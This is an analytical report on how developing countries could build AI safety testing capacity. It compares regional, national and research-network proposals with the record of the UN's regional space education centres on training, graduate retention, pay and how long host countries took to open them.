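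The laboratories have their own reason to want this knowledge, since a criminal anywhere can type a request in Thai if the safeguards are weaker in Thai. By one estimate, Americans lost $3.5 billion to Southeast Asian scammers in 2023. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore suggest that Western governments and AI companies give the region computing credits and exchange doctoral students and senior researchers with it. Because both sides would benefit, this arrangement would probably survive a change of government better than pure aid would.

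One ASEAN member, Singapore, already does this work. Its AI safety institute took part in a first pilot of joint testing with its American and British counterparts in November 2024. An evaluator from Laos or Cambodia could learn by working there for a few months, without waiting for a regional school. But Singapore is rich, so its institute is only weak evidence that its poorer neighbours could support one.

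### National institutes

A national AI safety institute is most likely to reach someone who will act on its results. It can warn a ministry before the ministry signs a contract, or give its findings to a regulator. A foreign developer that may ignore a university's letter is more likely to answer one from a state that can restrict its product. An institute can also have its own line in the national budget, although finance ministries do cut such lines.

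Few developing countries have a dedicated AI safety institute or agency. In February 2026, Dias reviewed the field for Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include AI companies and research groups. The review, *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, identified India and China as having such a body. Neither belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the group of governments that compares evaluation methods. Kenya was the network's only member from the developing world.

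More countries have written plans. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists about 17 African countries that had adopted a national AI strategy by April 2026, including Kenya and Nigeria in 2025. A strategy can promise an institute, but somebody then has to pay for it. Dias compared what several governments had set aside:

| Government | Allocation (millions of US dollars) |
|---|---|
| United States | 82 |
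| United Kingdom | 65 |
| European Union | 51 |
| Canada | 36.5 |
| Brazil | 7 |
| India | 2 |

The comparison is rough because the figures for India and Brazil are initial allocations for trust and safety work, while the others are 2025 allocations for AI safety institutes. Even so, Britain's figure is more than thirty times India's, although India has about twenty times as many people and far more languages to cover.

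Two million dollars would still pay for many simple tests. Dias cites HELM, a large Stanford University evaluation that sent about 17 million queries to 30 models. Using the closed models through their companies' online services cost $38,001, and running the open ones took about 19,500 hours of chip time. At three dollars an hour, the whole evaluation would cost just under $100,000, or about 5 per cent of India's allocation. The Hausa fraud test, with 2,500 answers from one model, would cost a tiny fraction of that. Tests of a model's hacking ability cost much more.

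The larger expense is people who can adapt a test to the country, and a government cannot hire a team with those skills at a week's notice, as it can rent chips by the hour. BBQ, a widely used test of whether a model relies on social stereotypes, covers race, religion and disability but not caste. Making an Indian version took several steps before the first experiment. Evaluators went through the question templates by hand, adding or rewriting them. Reviewers then checked that the questions made sense in India, and translators checked machine translations into seven languages. The evaluators also had to develop new ways of scoring.

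Belonging to the international network could help a small institute do more with its budget. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that members learn about risks that other governments would not otherwise disclose, practise on joint tests, and have a say in methods that others may later treat as standard. Most developing countries now have no such influence. According to UN High-level Advisory Body on AI figures cited by Dias, 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI governance efforts outside the UN.

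Kenya has no obligation to share what it learns there, and governments in the region often see one another as rivals for investment. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, told African governments at a roundtable in New Delhi in February to "stop competing" over who builds the best data centres, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026).

Chinasa Okolo, one of the three who had proposed the regional task force, told the same roundtable that Africa needed AI safety institutes to evaluate systems independently. Okolo suggested modelling them partly on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but adapting the design to local needs. The two ideas are broadly compatible, since the task force would support national units until they could manage alone. But some countries may never be able to afford a national unit, which would leave the task force with no one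 to take over its testing there.

### Networks of research groups

Researchers can organise without waiting for their governments. On 20 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, five organisations launched the Global South AI Safety Research Network, which they introduced there as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founders are Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group; the responsible-AI centre at IIT Madras; the Global Center for AI Governance; ITS Rio, a Brazilian technology policy institute; and the International Innovation Corps.

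Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that many developing countries are unlikely to have a safety institute soon, yet their hospitals, schools and courts are already adopting AI. She argued that civil-society groups work close enough to those places to see harms that a laboratory test would miss.

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of such a harm. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that translated the words correctly could still fail to recognise that she needs help quickly. An evaluator would not think to test for this without knowing the language or talking to midwives.

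The network announced five projects for its first year, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026):

- standard tests of how well AI models work in several languages
- a classification of the ways AI harms women and girls, as the basis for a database of incidents
- guidelines for governments buying AI systems
- better evaluation methods, which ITS Rio will help to develop through a study of AI's effects on jobs
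- an evaluation of whether AI tools for health information meet the needs of doctors and other health workers.

At least three of the five involve some form of evaluation, so the network's programme is much closer to safety testing than anything the UN's centres have announced. It is also broader than the safety testing most government institutes do. The multilingual tests would come closest to the Hausa fraud test if they covered harmful requests as well as the quality of answers.

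The purchasing guidelines may prove the most valuable of the five. This route's main weakness is that research groups have no power over developers, but a ministry about to buy a system has some. If it adopted the guidelines, it could refuse to sign until the system had passed a test in the languages the country's citizens speak. Aneja wanted all the network's evaluation work to feed into public policy eventually, and named purchasing as an important way to do this.

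The Indian government supports the network. Abhishek Singh of its AI programme said that identifying risks was not enough and that countries needed the technical tools to measure them. He also linked the network to commitments that AI companies had made at the summit to share data on how people use their models and to develop multilingual tests. Outside groups could check whether the companies keep these commitments, though this may be hard if the companies decide what to share.

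Microsoft's Natasha Crampton raised the problem of scale. Careful work with local communities takes time, and the world has thousands of languages. Chenai Chair, director of the Masakhane African Languages Hub, told the meeting that the research organisation works on about 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. A test that takes a year to develop will also need updating for new models, and a group funded grant by grant may have moved on by then.

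Other research projects are smaller still. One AI project at the University of Cape Town aims to train at least 20 researchers from seven or more countries and influence policy in at least two African states, according to the university's *Impact & Outcomes*. Twenty good evaluators would be a real gain in a field this small, and perhaps enough to staff two or three testing teams if somebody hired them. The university is also starting an African Compute Initiative, which will give researchers at universities across the continent access to its AI chips. That would remove one practical reason for a regional centre.

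Balaraman Ravindran, who leads the Madras centre, warned that several such networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the UN, and asked them to coordinate. IIT Madras belongs to both this network and the UN-supported one. The overlap could be useful because the same people could take tests from one network and teach them in the other. But it could equally take up their time with meetings, and developing countries have few researchers to spare.

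### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2026, just before the World AI Conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. China had proposed it a year earlier but had not received formal approval. The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

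At the same time, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries Chinese funding over five years for 5,000 AI research projects, along with training programmes, seminars and cooperation centres. The offer covers members of ASEAN, the African Union, the Arab League and several other groups, so countries can apparently benefit without joining the new organisation.

The attraction of China's offer is its size. The UN can invite others to pay for AI training, whereas China can pay for it directly. Xi did not reserve any of the 5,000 projects planned over five years for safety testing, but if only one in a hundred dealt with it, there would be 50, ten times the total number of projects the Global South network has announced. China also has its own evaluators who could teach.

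A government might reasonably worry about evaluators' independence. Chinese companies make some of the models that evaluators in Africa and Asia will want to test. Many of these models are open-weight, so a team could test them without the developer's permission, but a team whose salaries and equipment come from China may hesitate to publish a serious weakness in a Chinese model. The same concern applies to the Google and Microsoft employees on the Africa AI Council, and to the evaluation infrastructure and data that Microsoft promised when the Global South network launched. A centre with several funders from rival countries would be safer than one that relies on a single funder.

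Southeast Asian governments may already be in that position. ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn, called in Shanghai for closer coordination with China on standards, training and safety norms. Japan offered a partnership four months later. If the ASEAN network accepts help from both countries, its evaluators could test Chinese and Western models without depending on either side's goodwill.

### Whether training is what is missing

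All these proposals, like the one for UN-affiliated centres, assume that developing countries need more people with the right skills. Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa and found that skills were scarce. But Dias also described legal and political hurdles that would remain even if skills were plentiful.

Even if the West African central bank already had a team of excellent evaluators, and they had found the weakness in Hausa, they might have no law to point to, because most developing countries don't require AI systems to be tested. Commercial pressure is weak too, since few of these countries have many AI developers of their own. At the Global South network's launch, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said that "there is no penalty of not being safe." One of Dias's interviewees said that the companies in developing countries that check their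 AI systems are mainly those with foreign clients, and that they do it because of rules such as the European Union's AI Act.

The team might also struggle to get data, because the fraud records they need contain personal information. In Kenya, the research organisation AICE Africa has had to combine blockchain cryptography with federated learning, in which a model learns from data that stays on separate local devices, to assess AI safety without breaking data protection laws. Both techniques are difficult and expensive. Removing names and other identifying details could have protected people equally well for much less money, according to Dias, but the law did not allow this alternative.

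Politics may be the hardest part. A government dealing with hunger or ethnic violence will not put AI testing first, and ministers who hope AI will bring growth often believe testing would slow it down. They may also fear retaliation. The EU's rules for foreign AI companies have drawn threats of tariffs, and a country that depends on foreign aid is much less able to resist such threats.

On this view, a donor could fund a regional centre for ten years without removing any of these obstacles, and the centre's graduates would have no one to do evaluations for. This objection is serious because evaluation capacity does not last unless someone uses the results.

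The best reply is that only people who understand AI can remove the obstacles. Thigo told the African roundtable that most governments on the continent lack comprehensive AI policies and the technical talent to carry them out, and that many of them think "AI is ChatGPT". An official who thinks that will not write a sensible testing requirement, or know which exemption to add to a data protection law so that evaluators can use anonymised fraud records.

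Political will also depends partly on documented evidence of harm. Okolo pointed out that databases of AI incidents contain little about Africa, and that a search for "Africa" returns entries about African Americans. Ministers who see no documented cases of harm in their own country have little reason to spend money on preventing it. African universities have already had trouble with automated grading systems, Okolo said, and a few trained researchers could find and record many more cases.

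This reply is convincing on laws, data and political will, but much less so on retaliation, because a country with excellent evaluators can still be unable to afford a tariff. The regional bodies have an advantage here, since forty African governments asking for the same test would be harder to punish than Kenya or Ghana alone, and developers would have more to lose by leaving the market.

The reply also supports a different sort of training from that of the space centres. The officials who write laws and purchasing contracts need to know what an AI test can show, but they do not need nine months of technical study to learn it. A ministry might need only two or three such officials. Without them, a regional centre could train evaluators much faster than governments found work for those evaluators.

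A ministry could start by asking for a safety test in Hausa the next time it buys an AI system. It may not need a new AI law to do this, and a seller that wants the contract has a reason to cooperate. Thigo argued in New Delhi for using companies' interest in African markets this way, with safety benchmarks and audits as part of the purchase. The first such contract would give a local testing team a client and probably some income.

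## Did training people leave local institutions behind?

A testing team must be able to take on a second contract even if its best evaluator has left since the first. The space centres offer some evidence on how likely that is, since the oldest, in India, has been teaching for thirty years. The figures for how many people the centres have trained are usable, but those for what these people built in their home countries are much weaker.

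### About 3,400 postgraduates

By the end of 2024 the six centres had trained about 3,400 postgraduates, a third of them in India. The totals below and the 2024 graduate figures come from UNOOSA's *From Strategy to Action* (2025), and the 2023 graduate figures come from its previous annual report, *A Year of Transition*.

| Centre | Postgraduates to date | Graduates in 2023 | Graduates in 2024 | Countries that have benefited |
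|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1,129 | 39 | 36 | 65 |
| Nigerian | 673 | 23 | 29 | 19 |
| Moroccan | 575 | 15 | 28 | 22 |
| Latin American | 401 | 6 | not reported | 20 |
| Chinese | 395 | 42 | 15 | 33 |
| Jordanian | 221 | 7 | not reported | not reported |

The whole system therefore produces a little over a hundred graduates a year. The Chinese centre, RCSSTEAP, says its own total had risen to 465 master's and doctoral trainees from 40 developing countries by September 2025. That is about 43 for each year it has been open.

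India's centre has had the steadiest enrolment. It had taught 719 people on its postgraduate courses by June 2014, according to UNOOSA's *Report on the Meeting of the Directors of the Regional Centres* (2015), or about 40 a year since the first course in 1996. It taught 410 more over the next ten years, at nearly the same rate. Nigeria's centre started slowly, with 30 participants in its first five academic years, and then took 45 in 2006 alone. The Latin American centre slowed down. It had 210 graduates by 2007, most of them from five annual courses in Brazil, but has added only 191 in the seventeen years since. Neither its total nor Jordan's changed between the last two annual reports.

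These numbers are rough. If both annual reports are right, the six centres gained 1,216 postgraduates during 2024, a year in which four of them reported 108 graduates and the other two reported none. Most of the gap comes from India, whose total jumps from 196 to 1,129. The lower figure may be a count of master's degrees. It cannot include everyone who took a postgraduate course, since the centre had passed 700 a decade earlier. China's total rose by 172 in a year with 15 graduates, perhaps because one report counted people who had finished and the other counted everyone who had enrolled. UNOOSA's 2008 booklet on the first four centres is itself inconsistent, giving Nigeria "about 120" participants in the text and 133 in a table. The totals are good enough to show the size of the effort, but not to compare one centre's performance with another's.

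### One or two people per country

How graduates are spread across countries matters more for institutions. The United Nations reported in 1998 that India's first remote sensing course, held in 1996, had 25 participants from 14 countries. The twenty-fifth edition of the same course had 18 participants from 12 countries, according to UNOOSA's *Annual Report 2022*. The pattern has hardly changed in a quarter of a century, with each country usually sending one or two people.

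The Moroccan centre had taught 287 students from 19 countries by 2014, after about fourteen years of courses, or roughly one student per country per year. Nigeria's records for its remote sensing course show that Gambia, Zambia, Sierra Leone, Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of Congo each sent only one person between 2000 and 2008.

One person trained to read satellite images might map a flood for the Gambian government, which would otherwise have to wait for a foreign agency. But if that person is promoted, falls ill or moves abroad, the government has to wait again. While that person is in the job, nobody else can check the work, and a safety test needs a second reviewer even more than a flood map does.

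In the model's defence, a country that sends one person a year could have ten specialists after a decade, which is plenty for a small unit. This works only if most of them stay in the field and several end up with the same employer. A remote sensing graduate in the forestry department, another in a university and a third in a telephone company may know each other and swap advice, but none of them has a colleague to hand the work to.

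The totals that centres advertise can also be large even when few people take the long course. By 2014 the Moroccan centre had welcomed 1,800 experts to its conferences and workshops, six times the number of its postgraduate students. The Chinese centre has taught over 2,000 people on short programmes and 465 on long ones, and nearly half of the 1,360 students the Indian centre had taught by 2014 took something shorter than the postgraduate course. The UN founded the centres because workshops were not enough, but the centres also proved to be good places to hold workshops, which can draw on their permanent staff. A new AI centre could therefore report thousands of trainees within a few years while educating very few people who could design a test.

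### The year at home

The founders foresaw that graduates might be isolated when they returned home, and they intended the year-long project there to address this. If the project went well, the employer would have a working method and a reason to keep it going.

By 2014, 121 of the Indian centre's 719 postgraduates (17 per cent) had gone on to the master's degree that normally follows the project. In Morocco, 82 of 287 (29 per cent) had done so. Brazil's campus counted projects instead of degrees. By 2008, its 190 participants had finished 44 projects, which means 23 per cent of participants had finished one if each project had a single author.

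The figures don't show that about three quarters of the projects failed, because students could lack a degree for other reasons. Some had not had time to earn one. If the 80 or so who had finished the Indian course within the previous two years are left out, the share with a degree rises to 19 per cent. Many of the rest had little to gain from the degree, because the centre's entry rules meant that scientists already had a master's when they arrived. In Morocco the student also has to write a thesis and defend it before a jury. A meteorologist could spend a year building a useful drought map, hand it to the ministry and never write the thesis.

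The degree is also an imperfect sign of success. In India, a student can earn it by staying a second year on a fellowship instead of going home to do the project, so some of the 121 may never have done a project in their own country.

Still, the 17 per cent would become a majority only if a great many projects, such as drought maps, had gone undocumented. The home year was most likely the weakest part of the course. Students have teachers, classmates, equipment and usually a scholarship for the first nine months, but they do the project at home on top of a normal workload, with a supervisor in another country. Morocco's share did improve. Just over 150 people had completed its courses by 2008, and 35 of them had the master's. Over the next six years its students earned 47 more degrees, about one for every three students it added, though some of those degrees probably went to people from the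 earlier courses who had finished late.

An AI centre should keep the home project but change when it counts as finished. A student from a West African central bank could agree with the bank, before the course, to come back and run the Hausa fraud test on whichever chatbot the bank was then considering. The project would end once the bank's fraud department had decided what to do about the results. This standard would be harder to meet than a thesis in one respect, because someone besides the student has to want the results. The centre would also learn within a year whether the student's employer had any use for an evaluator.

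### What graduates did next

Governments that sent students were supposed to keep them in suitable posts for at least three to five years. UNOOSA's published summaries count courses, students, degrees and countries, so they don't show whether any government did this. Finding out would require asking each ministry what each graduate was doing three years later.

The centres' own accounts of their alumni, included in the summaries, are encouraging. The Moroccan centre told UNOOSA in 2014 that up to 90 per cent of its students return to their home countries. The Latin American centre went further in 2008, reporting that 90 per cent of its 210 graduates were still working in remote sensing or mapping in their own countries.

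"Up to 90 per cent" is a maximum and could describe only the best year. Returning home is also the least one would expect of students whose scholarship has ended and whose home project is about to start, and Moroccan students at a school in Rabat were already in their own country. The Latin American figure is more useful because it covers what kind of work graduates did as well as where they lived. But the Brazilian courses had begun only in 2003, so many of these graduates had been home for just a year or two when the centre counted them, which is too soon to show whether they built lasting institutions.

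Retention may really have been high, because the centres looked for experienced people who already had jobs. The Chinese centre still recruits mainly through space agencies, government departments and its member states, whose nominees are either professionals in the field or being trained for it. Someone with ten years in a weather service, a pension and children at school is unlikely to emigrate because of a nine-month diploma. Most such people would have stayed anyway, so the centres cannot take credit for keeping them. An AI centre should still choose people with a post to return to if doing so keeps trained people in the country.

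The best evidence that the training had a lasting local effect is that some alumni became teachers. The Moroccan centre said that "in many cases" its alumni had begun teaching space courses at local universities, and alumni of the Indian centre reported that they had introduced new courses and teaching methods. A university course is a modest institution, but once established it can continue after the person who proposed it leaves, and it trains people who could never have gone to Rabat or Dehradun. Neither centre gave the number of courses or said how many were still running.

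Indian alumni also said that they had risen to managerial posts. These promotions may help their departments, since a manager who understands satellite images will ask for them, but can also leave a department without anyone who processes the images. Similarly, an AI evaluator promoted to head of digital policy would be better at commissioning safety tests but would no longer run them.

The clearest case of lasting expertise is the Indian centre itself. It regularly provides experts for missions in which UN-SPIDER, a UN disaster programme, advises Asian governments on using satellite data. Similar continuing demand for expertise cannot be shown for most of the places its students returned to. The centre can provide these experts because it sits inside India's national space institutes, whose scientists do much of the teaching.

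UNOOSA makes its strongest claims about new institutions for a different programme, KiboCUBE, which it runs with Japan's space agency. Teams from developing countries compete for the chance to put a small satellite into orbit from the International Space Station. UNOOSA reports that the programme enabled Kenya, Guatemala, Mauritius and Moldova to launch their first satellites, and that this often led to national space agencies and space policies. UNOOSA is judging its own programme, however, and a country that enters such a competition is probably already thinking about a space agency. But Moldova's satellite came from its technical university, which later won a place for another experiment on a satellite built in Dubai. That second project suggests lasting capacity, as far as outsiders can judge it.

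The programmes' different designs may explain some of the difference in their results. The regional centres educate individuals in the hope that an institution will form around them, whereas KiboCUBE gives an existing institution a project too large for one person. To build a satellite, a university has to find engineers, get a radio licence and raise money for parts, and most of those arrangements are still in place after the satellite burns up.

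### What alumni cannot say about themselves

Former students usually speak kindly of their courses. India's National Remote Sensing Centre (NRSC) publishes comments from people who took a short course in 2025 on receiving and processing satellite data. In NRSC's *Alumni Network*, a participant from Sri Lanka called the course "extremely valuable". This comment does not show whether anyone in Colombo has started processing satellite data since the course.

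Surveys are better than testimonials, but people with good news are more likely to answer them. Suppose a centre writes to 100 graduates, 40 reply, and 36 of those say they use their training at work. The centre can truthfully announce that 90 per cent of respondents use their training, but the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if no non-respondents use it, to 96 per cent, if all of them do. The true share is probably somewhere in the middle, and the centre could narrow the range cheaply by telephoning 20 of the 60 who did not reply.

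Even perfect answers from every graduate would not show what their agencies would have done without the course. Remote sensing spread through governments everywhere after 1995, as images became cheaper and computers faster, and some mapping agencies would have adopted it without sending anyone to India. The fairest comparison would be with applicants the centre considered qualified but had no room for. If their agencies adopted satellite data just as quickly, the course made little difference to institutions, even if students liked it.

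An evaluation also has to survey employers, who know things that graduates may not. A short questionnaire to each department head, five years after the course, would settle more than a long collection of alumni profiles. Department heads could report whether a second person can do the work, whether the work continued when the graduate was away for six months, and whether the department has used the results for a decision this year.

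The UN has experience with all of this. With Sweden, it ran a yearly remote sensing course for university teachers from developing countries so that they would start their own courses. UNOOSA ran the eleventh course in Stockholm and Kiruna in 2001, over a little more than five weeks. In October 1998, the UN had held a four-day workshop in Botswana just to evaluate the series. The Moroccan centre planned in 2008 to build a database of space experts in its member countries. Such a database, updated every year with each person's employer and current work, would have answered most of the questions about return rates by now.

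An AI centre should ask each student's employer what AI testing it does before the first class arrives. In most cases the answer will be none. The centre could ask again after one, three and five years. Collecting this information from the start takes little work, while reconstructing it for 719 people scattered over fifty countries would be a research project.

### Who would hire an evaluator

Graduates of the space centres usually had somewhere to work. Almost every country has a weather service and a mapping office, and many have a forestry department or disaster agency that needs both forecasts and maps. These bodies have permanent posts and daily work that continues whether or not a minister is interested. A forecaster who can read satellite images, for example, uses them every day.

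AI evaluators would have nothing equivalent to return to. Developing countries have so few safety institutes and testing laws that a graduate who went home from an AI centre next year might find no evaluator jobs advertised anywhere in the country.

That is less hopeless than it sounds, because the job need not have that title. Central banks already employ people who inspect the computer systems of commercial banks. Telephone regulators have engineers, standards bureaus have laboratories that test products such as cement and electrical plugs, and national audit offices examine what ministries buy. An inspector at any of these could start by spending a day a week on AI systems. Knowing the institution and its legal powers, the inspector would be much better placed than an outsider to get results to someone who could act on them.

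However, a part-time evaluator will fall behind on methods in a field that changes every few months, and the day a week set aside for testing is the first thing to be cut when a bank fails or the audit season begins. Weather services avoided this because satellite images made their main job easier. AI testing will be least likely to be cut where it also helps staff do their main job, for instance in a fraud department that already gets complaints about scam messages and wants to know which tools the criminals are using.

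Universities are the other natural employers for a centre's graduates, who could start courses there as the space alumni did. University evaluators would have time to read and students to help with scoring, but they would still need a regulator or ministry as a client.

So an AI centre should admit people through their employers and ask each employer to state in writing which post the student will return to and which system the student will test first. The 1998 plan included the first request. A specific task is easier to check on, and an employer that cannot name one is probably sending a student because the scholarship is free.

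### Pay, and leaving without moving

The next difficulty is keeping graduates. Hardly any government in a developing country has a standard salary for AI evaluators, because the job barely exists there. Evaluators would normally go on the civil service scale, which rewards years of service and recognised qualifications. A diploma that the personnel office doesn't recognise won't raise a graduate's salary, and in 2008 the Latin American centre was still planning to seek official recognition for its diplomas.

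Foreign employers are not bound by such a pay scale. If a regulator pays an evaluator $20,000 a year and a company abroad offers $100,000 for similar work, the regulator would have to give up five local salaries to match one offer. These figures are illustrative, but a gap of about that size would not be surprising in the software business. Paying twenty evaluators $100,000 each for one year would use up the $2 million that India first set aside for its trust and safety work, leaving nothing for computing.

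Space graduates also had foreign offers, but accepting one normally meant emigrating, and visas, family and language kept many at home. An AI evaluator can work for a company in London while living in Accra. That person would count as a success in any survey of whether graduates had returned home, but would add nothing to Ghana's ability to test AI. A 90 per cent return rate would therefore be close to meaningless for AI evaluators, although it is at least mildly reassuring for meteorologists. An AI centre should report who employs its graduates rather than where they live.

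Graduates who leave may still make AI safer. A Hausa speaker on a developer's own safety team might repair the chatbot's safeguards for every Hausa speaker at once, whereas a central bank can only request the repair. People who work abroad also learn methods that few employers at home could teach them, and some bring those methods back. For AI safety, a graduate working at a leading laboratory could well be the best outcome a centre ever has. But the bank would then be relying on the company's word that the repair had worked, which local evaluators were meant to prevent.

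Fellowships in AI safety face the same choice, though the people running them may not notice it. When a famous laboratory hires a researcher trained in Nairobi or São Paulo, the programme's staff have good reason to be proud, and its funders will probably be pleased. Most such programmes are only a few years old, so even complete records would cover only their alumni's first or second jobs. The University of Cape Town plans for about 20 researchers in its project, or about three per country. To find out whether the project has strengthened African institutions, its staff will have to count how many researchers hold posts in Africa, separately from how many are doing well.

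Some governments deal with this through bonds, which require graduates of state-funded courses to work for the state for several years or repay the cost. A bond would be easier to enforce against someone in Accra than against someone who had moved to London. But a bond doesn't ensure that graduates have work to do, and bored evaluators serving out their bonds would make a poor testing team. A fairer bond would release graduates whose employers assigned them no testing within the first year.

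Employers could also let evaluators top up their pay with outside work, as many universities do. That is riskier than usual here, because the richest clients are the companies whose models the evaluators have to judge. Employers also don't have to pay everyone like a programmer. AI coding tools can already do much of the programming for a test, so a team's scarcest members may be specialists such as fraud investigators or Hausa linguists. Foreign companies will want to hire them too, but less often than they want to hire engineers.

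### Train the team, not the person

Some people will leave whatever the employer does, so a country needs to train enough evaluators for the work to carry on without them. Suppose a quarter of evaluators leave each year, which would not be unusual for technical staff with better offers. A country that trains one person has a 24 per cent chance of still having that person in the post after five years. If it trains six, and each decides independently whether to leave, there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one will still be there to teach newcomers. The real chance is somewhat lower, because people tend to leave when their colleagues do.

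A six-person team that loses a quarter of its members each year needs one or two replacements annually. A regional centre can supply about that many per country. The Nigerian centre had 29 graduates in 2024, or about one and a half for each of the 19 countries it has served. The space centres are therefore roughly the right size to maintain a small team in every country of a region, provided that the teams already exist and every graduate joins one.

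The space centres are badly suited to creating such teams because they admit one or two students per country. An AI centre with 30 places could instead take six people from each of five countries, such as two from the central bank, two from the telecoms regulator, a linguist from the university and a lawyer who drafts purchasing contracts. They would learn together, share one home project and return as a team. After that, each country would need only one or two places a year for replacements.

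The objection is political. In a region of 19 countries, admitting five new teams a year would leave the last countries waiting until the fourth year, and longer once replacements began to take up places. The governments still waiting also sit on the governing board, and will ask why they should support a school that has no room for their people. Admitting one student per country each year is a very good way to keep the board content, even though it is a poor way to build a testing team.

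## Does a host country build a regional centre or a national one?

A governing board can allocate places only on courses that the host country can run. The host provides the classrooms, most of the teachers and usually the director, so it has far more influence over a space centre's daily work than the UN or the other member states. It could use that influence to serve the region or treat the centre as another national institute with some foreign students. The centres don't fit neatly into these two categories, because the Indian centre has the strongest national institutions behind it and has also taught students from more than 50 countries.

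### India's working institutes

India's centre held its courses at existing institutes of the government's Department of Space, where the staff taught the work they already did. The United Nations noted in 2000 that the remote sensing institute in Dehradun had trained more than 3,000 people over three decades. Of the two institutes in Ahmedabad, one had its own stations for receiving satellite data and the other had one of the longest series of ozone measurements. The first course began on 1 April 1996, five months after the centre opened, and courses in the other three subjects had begun by June 1998.

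In its 1998 report, the United Nations listed the staff and computers of three centres, of which only India's had opened:

| | India | Nigeria (planned) | Brazil (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching staff | 150 | 10 | 20 |
| Research staff | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Technical staff | 150 | 5 | 1 |
| Administrative staff | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Computers | 42, with more on request | 7 | 3 |

The Indian figures probably exaggerate the gap. The centre's courses had 13 to 25 students each at the time, so 150 people cannot have been teaching full time. Most were presumably institute scientists who gave a few lectures or supervised a project alongside their own work.

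Even so, this was a great advantage, because when a lecturer on radar images fell ill or changed jobs, the institute had others who could step in. Nigeria had ten teachers and planned to start with remote sensing alone, which was sensible because teaching all four subjects would have left two or three teachers for each. Brazil's centre also drew on a working institute, the National Institute for Space Research (INPE), which was to supply all the centre's teachers and researchers. But the centre had three ageing computers of its own and was still looking for money to buy more.

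### Nigeria's space agency takes charge

The Nigerian centre opened on a university campus in November 1998. Nigeria's National Space Research and Development Agency has administered it since 1999 and also uses it as its own centre for space education, according to UNOOSA's account of a directors' meeting in June 2014. Officially, the centre is still fully regional. COSPAR ISWAT's *African Regional Centre for Space Science and Technology Education in English*, a page from an international group of space-weather researchers, describes it as serving every English-speaking country in Africa, with a governing board of all the member states.

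The agency has probably helped the centre survive, because it has permanent staff and its own reasons to keep the centre open, unlike a board of foreign officials who meet occasionally. But it also has national priorities. By 2014 the centre was running school workshops, World Space Week carnivals and a robotics programme. Some of this outreach was regional, but Nigerian schoolchildren were much better placed to benefit from it than Zambian ones.

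The centre did keep one expensive regional commitment. It gave the students it selected full scholarships, including lodging and a monthly stipend, to attract people from other countries. A purely national school would have had little reason to do that.

### From inspection to first course

The hosts also differed in how soon they could start teaching after the UN had inspected them:

| Centre | UN inspection | Start of courses | Years between |
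|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1994 | April 1996 | 2 |
| Chinese | 2013 | 2015 | 2 |
| Moroccan | 1993 | April 2000 | 7 |
| Nigerian | 1993 | May 2000 | 7 |
| Latin American, Mexican campus | 1993 | 2002 (first activities) | 9 |
| Latin American, Brazilian campus | 1993 | 2003 | 10 |
| Jordanian | 1998 | October 2013 | 15 |

The two fastest hosts put their centres inside large institutions that already had teachers. Before opening their centres, Morocco and Nigeria circulated draft agreements among the countries that shared their teaching language. Each centre's first course began about 18 months after its opening ceremony.

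Brazil and Mexico's agreement needed the approval of both countries' legislatures. The Brazilian Congress approved it in December 1997, and the Mexican Senate had ratified it by the middle of 1998. The UN expected the centre to open in 1998, but later moved the date to 2000 and then to 2001. The board did not meet until October 1999, and Brazil and the centre's secretariat signed the agreement for the Brazilian headquarters only in September 2000. The Mexican campus started work in 2002, at an astrophysics institute in the state of Puebla.

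Both legislatures had finished four years before the Mexican campus began, so they account for only part of the delay. Most of the remaining time seems to have been spent setting up a secretariat and settling terms with each host. A shortage of teachers does not explain the delay well, at least in Brazil, where INPE was already running workshops for the region while it waited.

Having two hosts did not make the centre more regional. By 2014, the Mexican campus was mapping flood risk in southern Mexico and working with Mexican universities on very small satellites. The centre still hoped for more exchanges of students and teachers between its two campuses, and for more countries to join.

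### Jordan's thirteen-year wait

Jordan's centre took the longest to open. UNOOSA chose Jordan as the host in 2000 and asked its government to draft an agreement for all the countries of western Asia to discuss and adopt. In March 2002, the United Nations listed Jordan's centre among those it had established and said that all the centres were running nine-month courses, but Jordan's had not yet opened. It was inaugurated ten years later under the patronage of King Abdullah II, according to the UN Information Service's *UN-affiliated Regional Centre for Space Science and Technology Education opens* (2012).

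The centre launched its first degree, a master's in remote sensing, with Mutah University in southern Jordan on 8 October 2013, according to UNOOSA slides about the centre. The slides also list some conferences in 2012, and the centre may have held short courses before the master's programme began, but it took thirteen years to offer a degree.

The official histories give no reason for the delay. The lack of a building cannot have been the main reason, because the centre opened in rooms borrowed from the Royal Jordanian Geographic Centre, the national mapping agency, and work on its own building started only in 2015. Negotiations between governments are a likelier cause. Thirteen states eventually signed the agreement, including Iraq, which was at war for much of the decade.

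Jordan's interest in space may also have grown slowly. Jordan joined the UN's space committee only in 2011, according to *Implementation of the Guidelines for the Long-term Sustainability* (2021), a case study by the Jordanian centre, RCSSTEWA. The centre opened the following year.

A donor who read the UN's 2002 report would have wrongly believed that western Asia had a working space education centre. Anyone funding a regional AI centre should therefore ask when it held its first course or, better, completed its first safety test, and give little weight to the date a government announced it.

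### Why Asia has two centres

The UN inspected six Asian countries in 1994, including China, before India became the host. China got its own centre twenty years later. The Chinese centre's own accounts do not explain why Asia needed a second one, but the membership lists suggest part of the answer. By 2014 the Indian centre's board had 16 member countries, including four of the six that the UN had inspected. The other two, China and Pakistan, have both fought wars with India and now belong to the Chinese centre.

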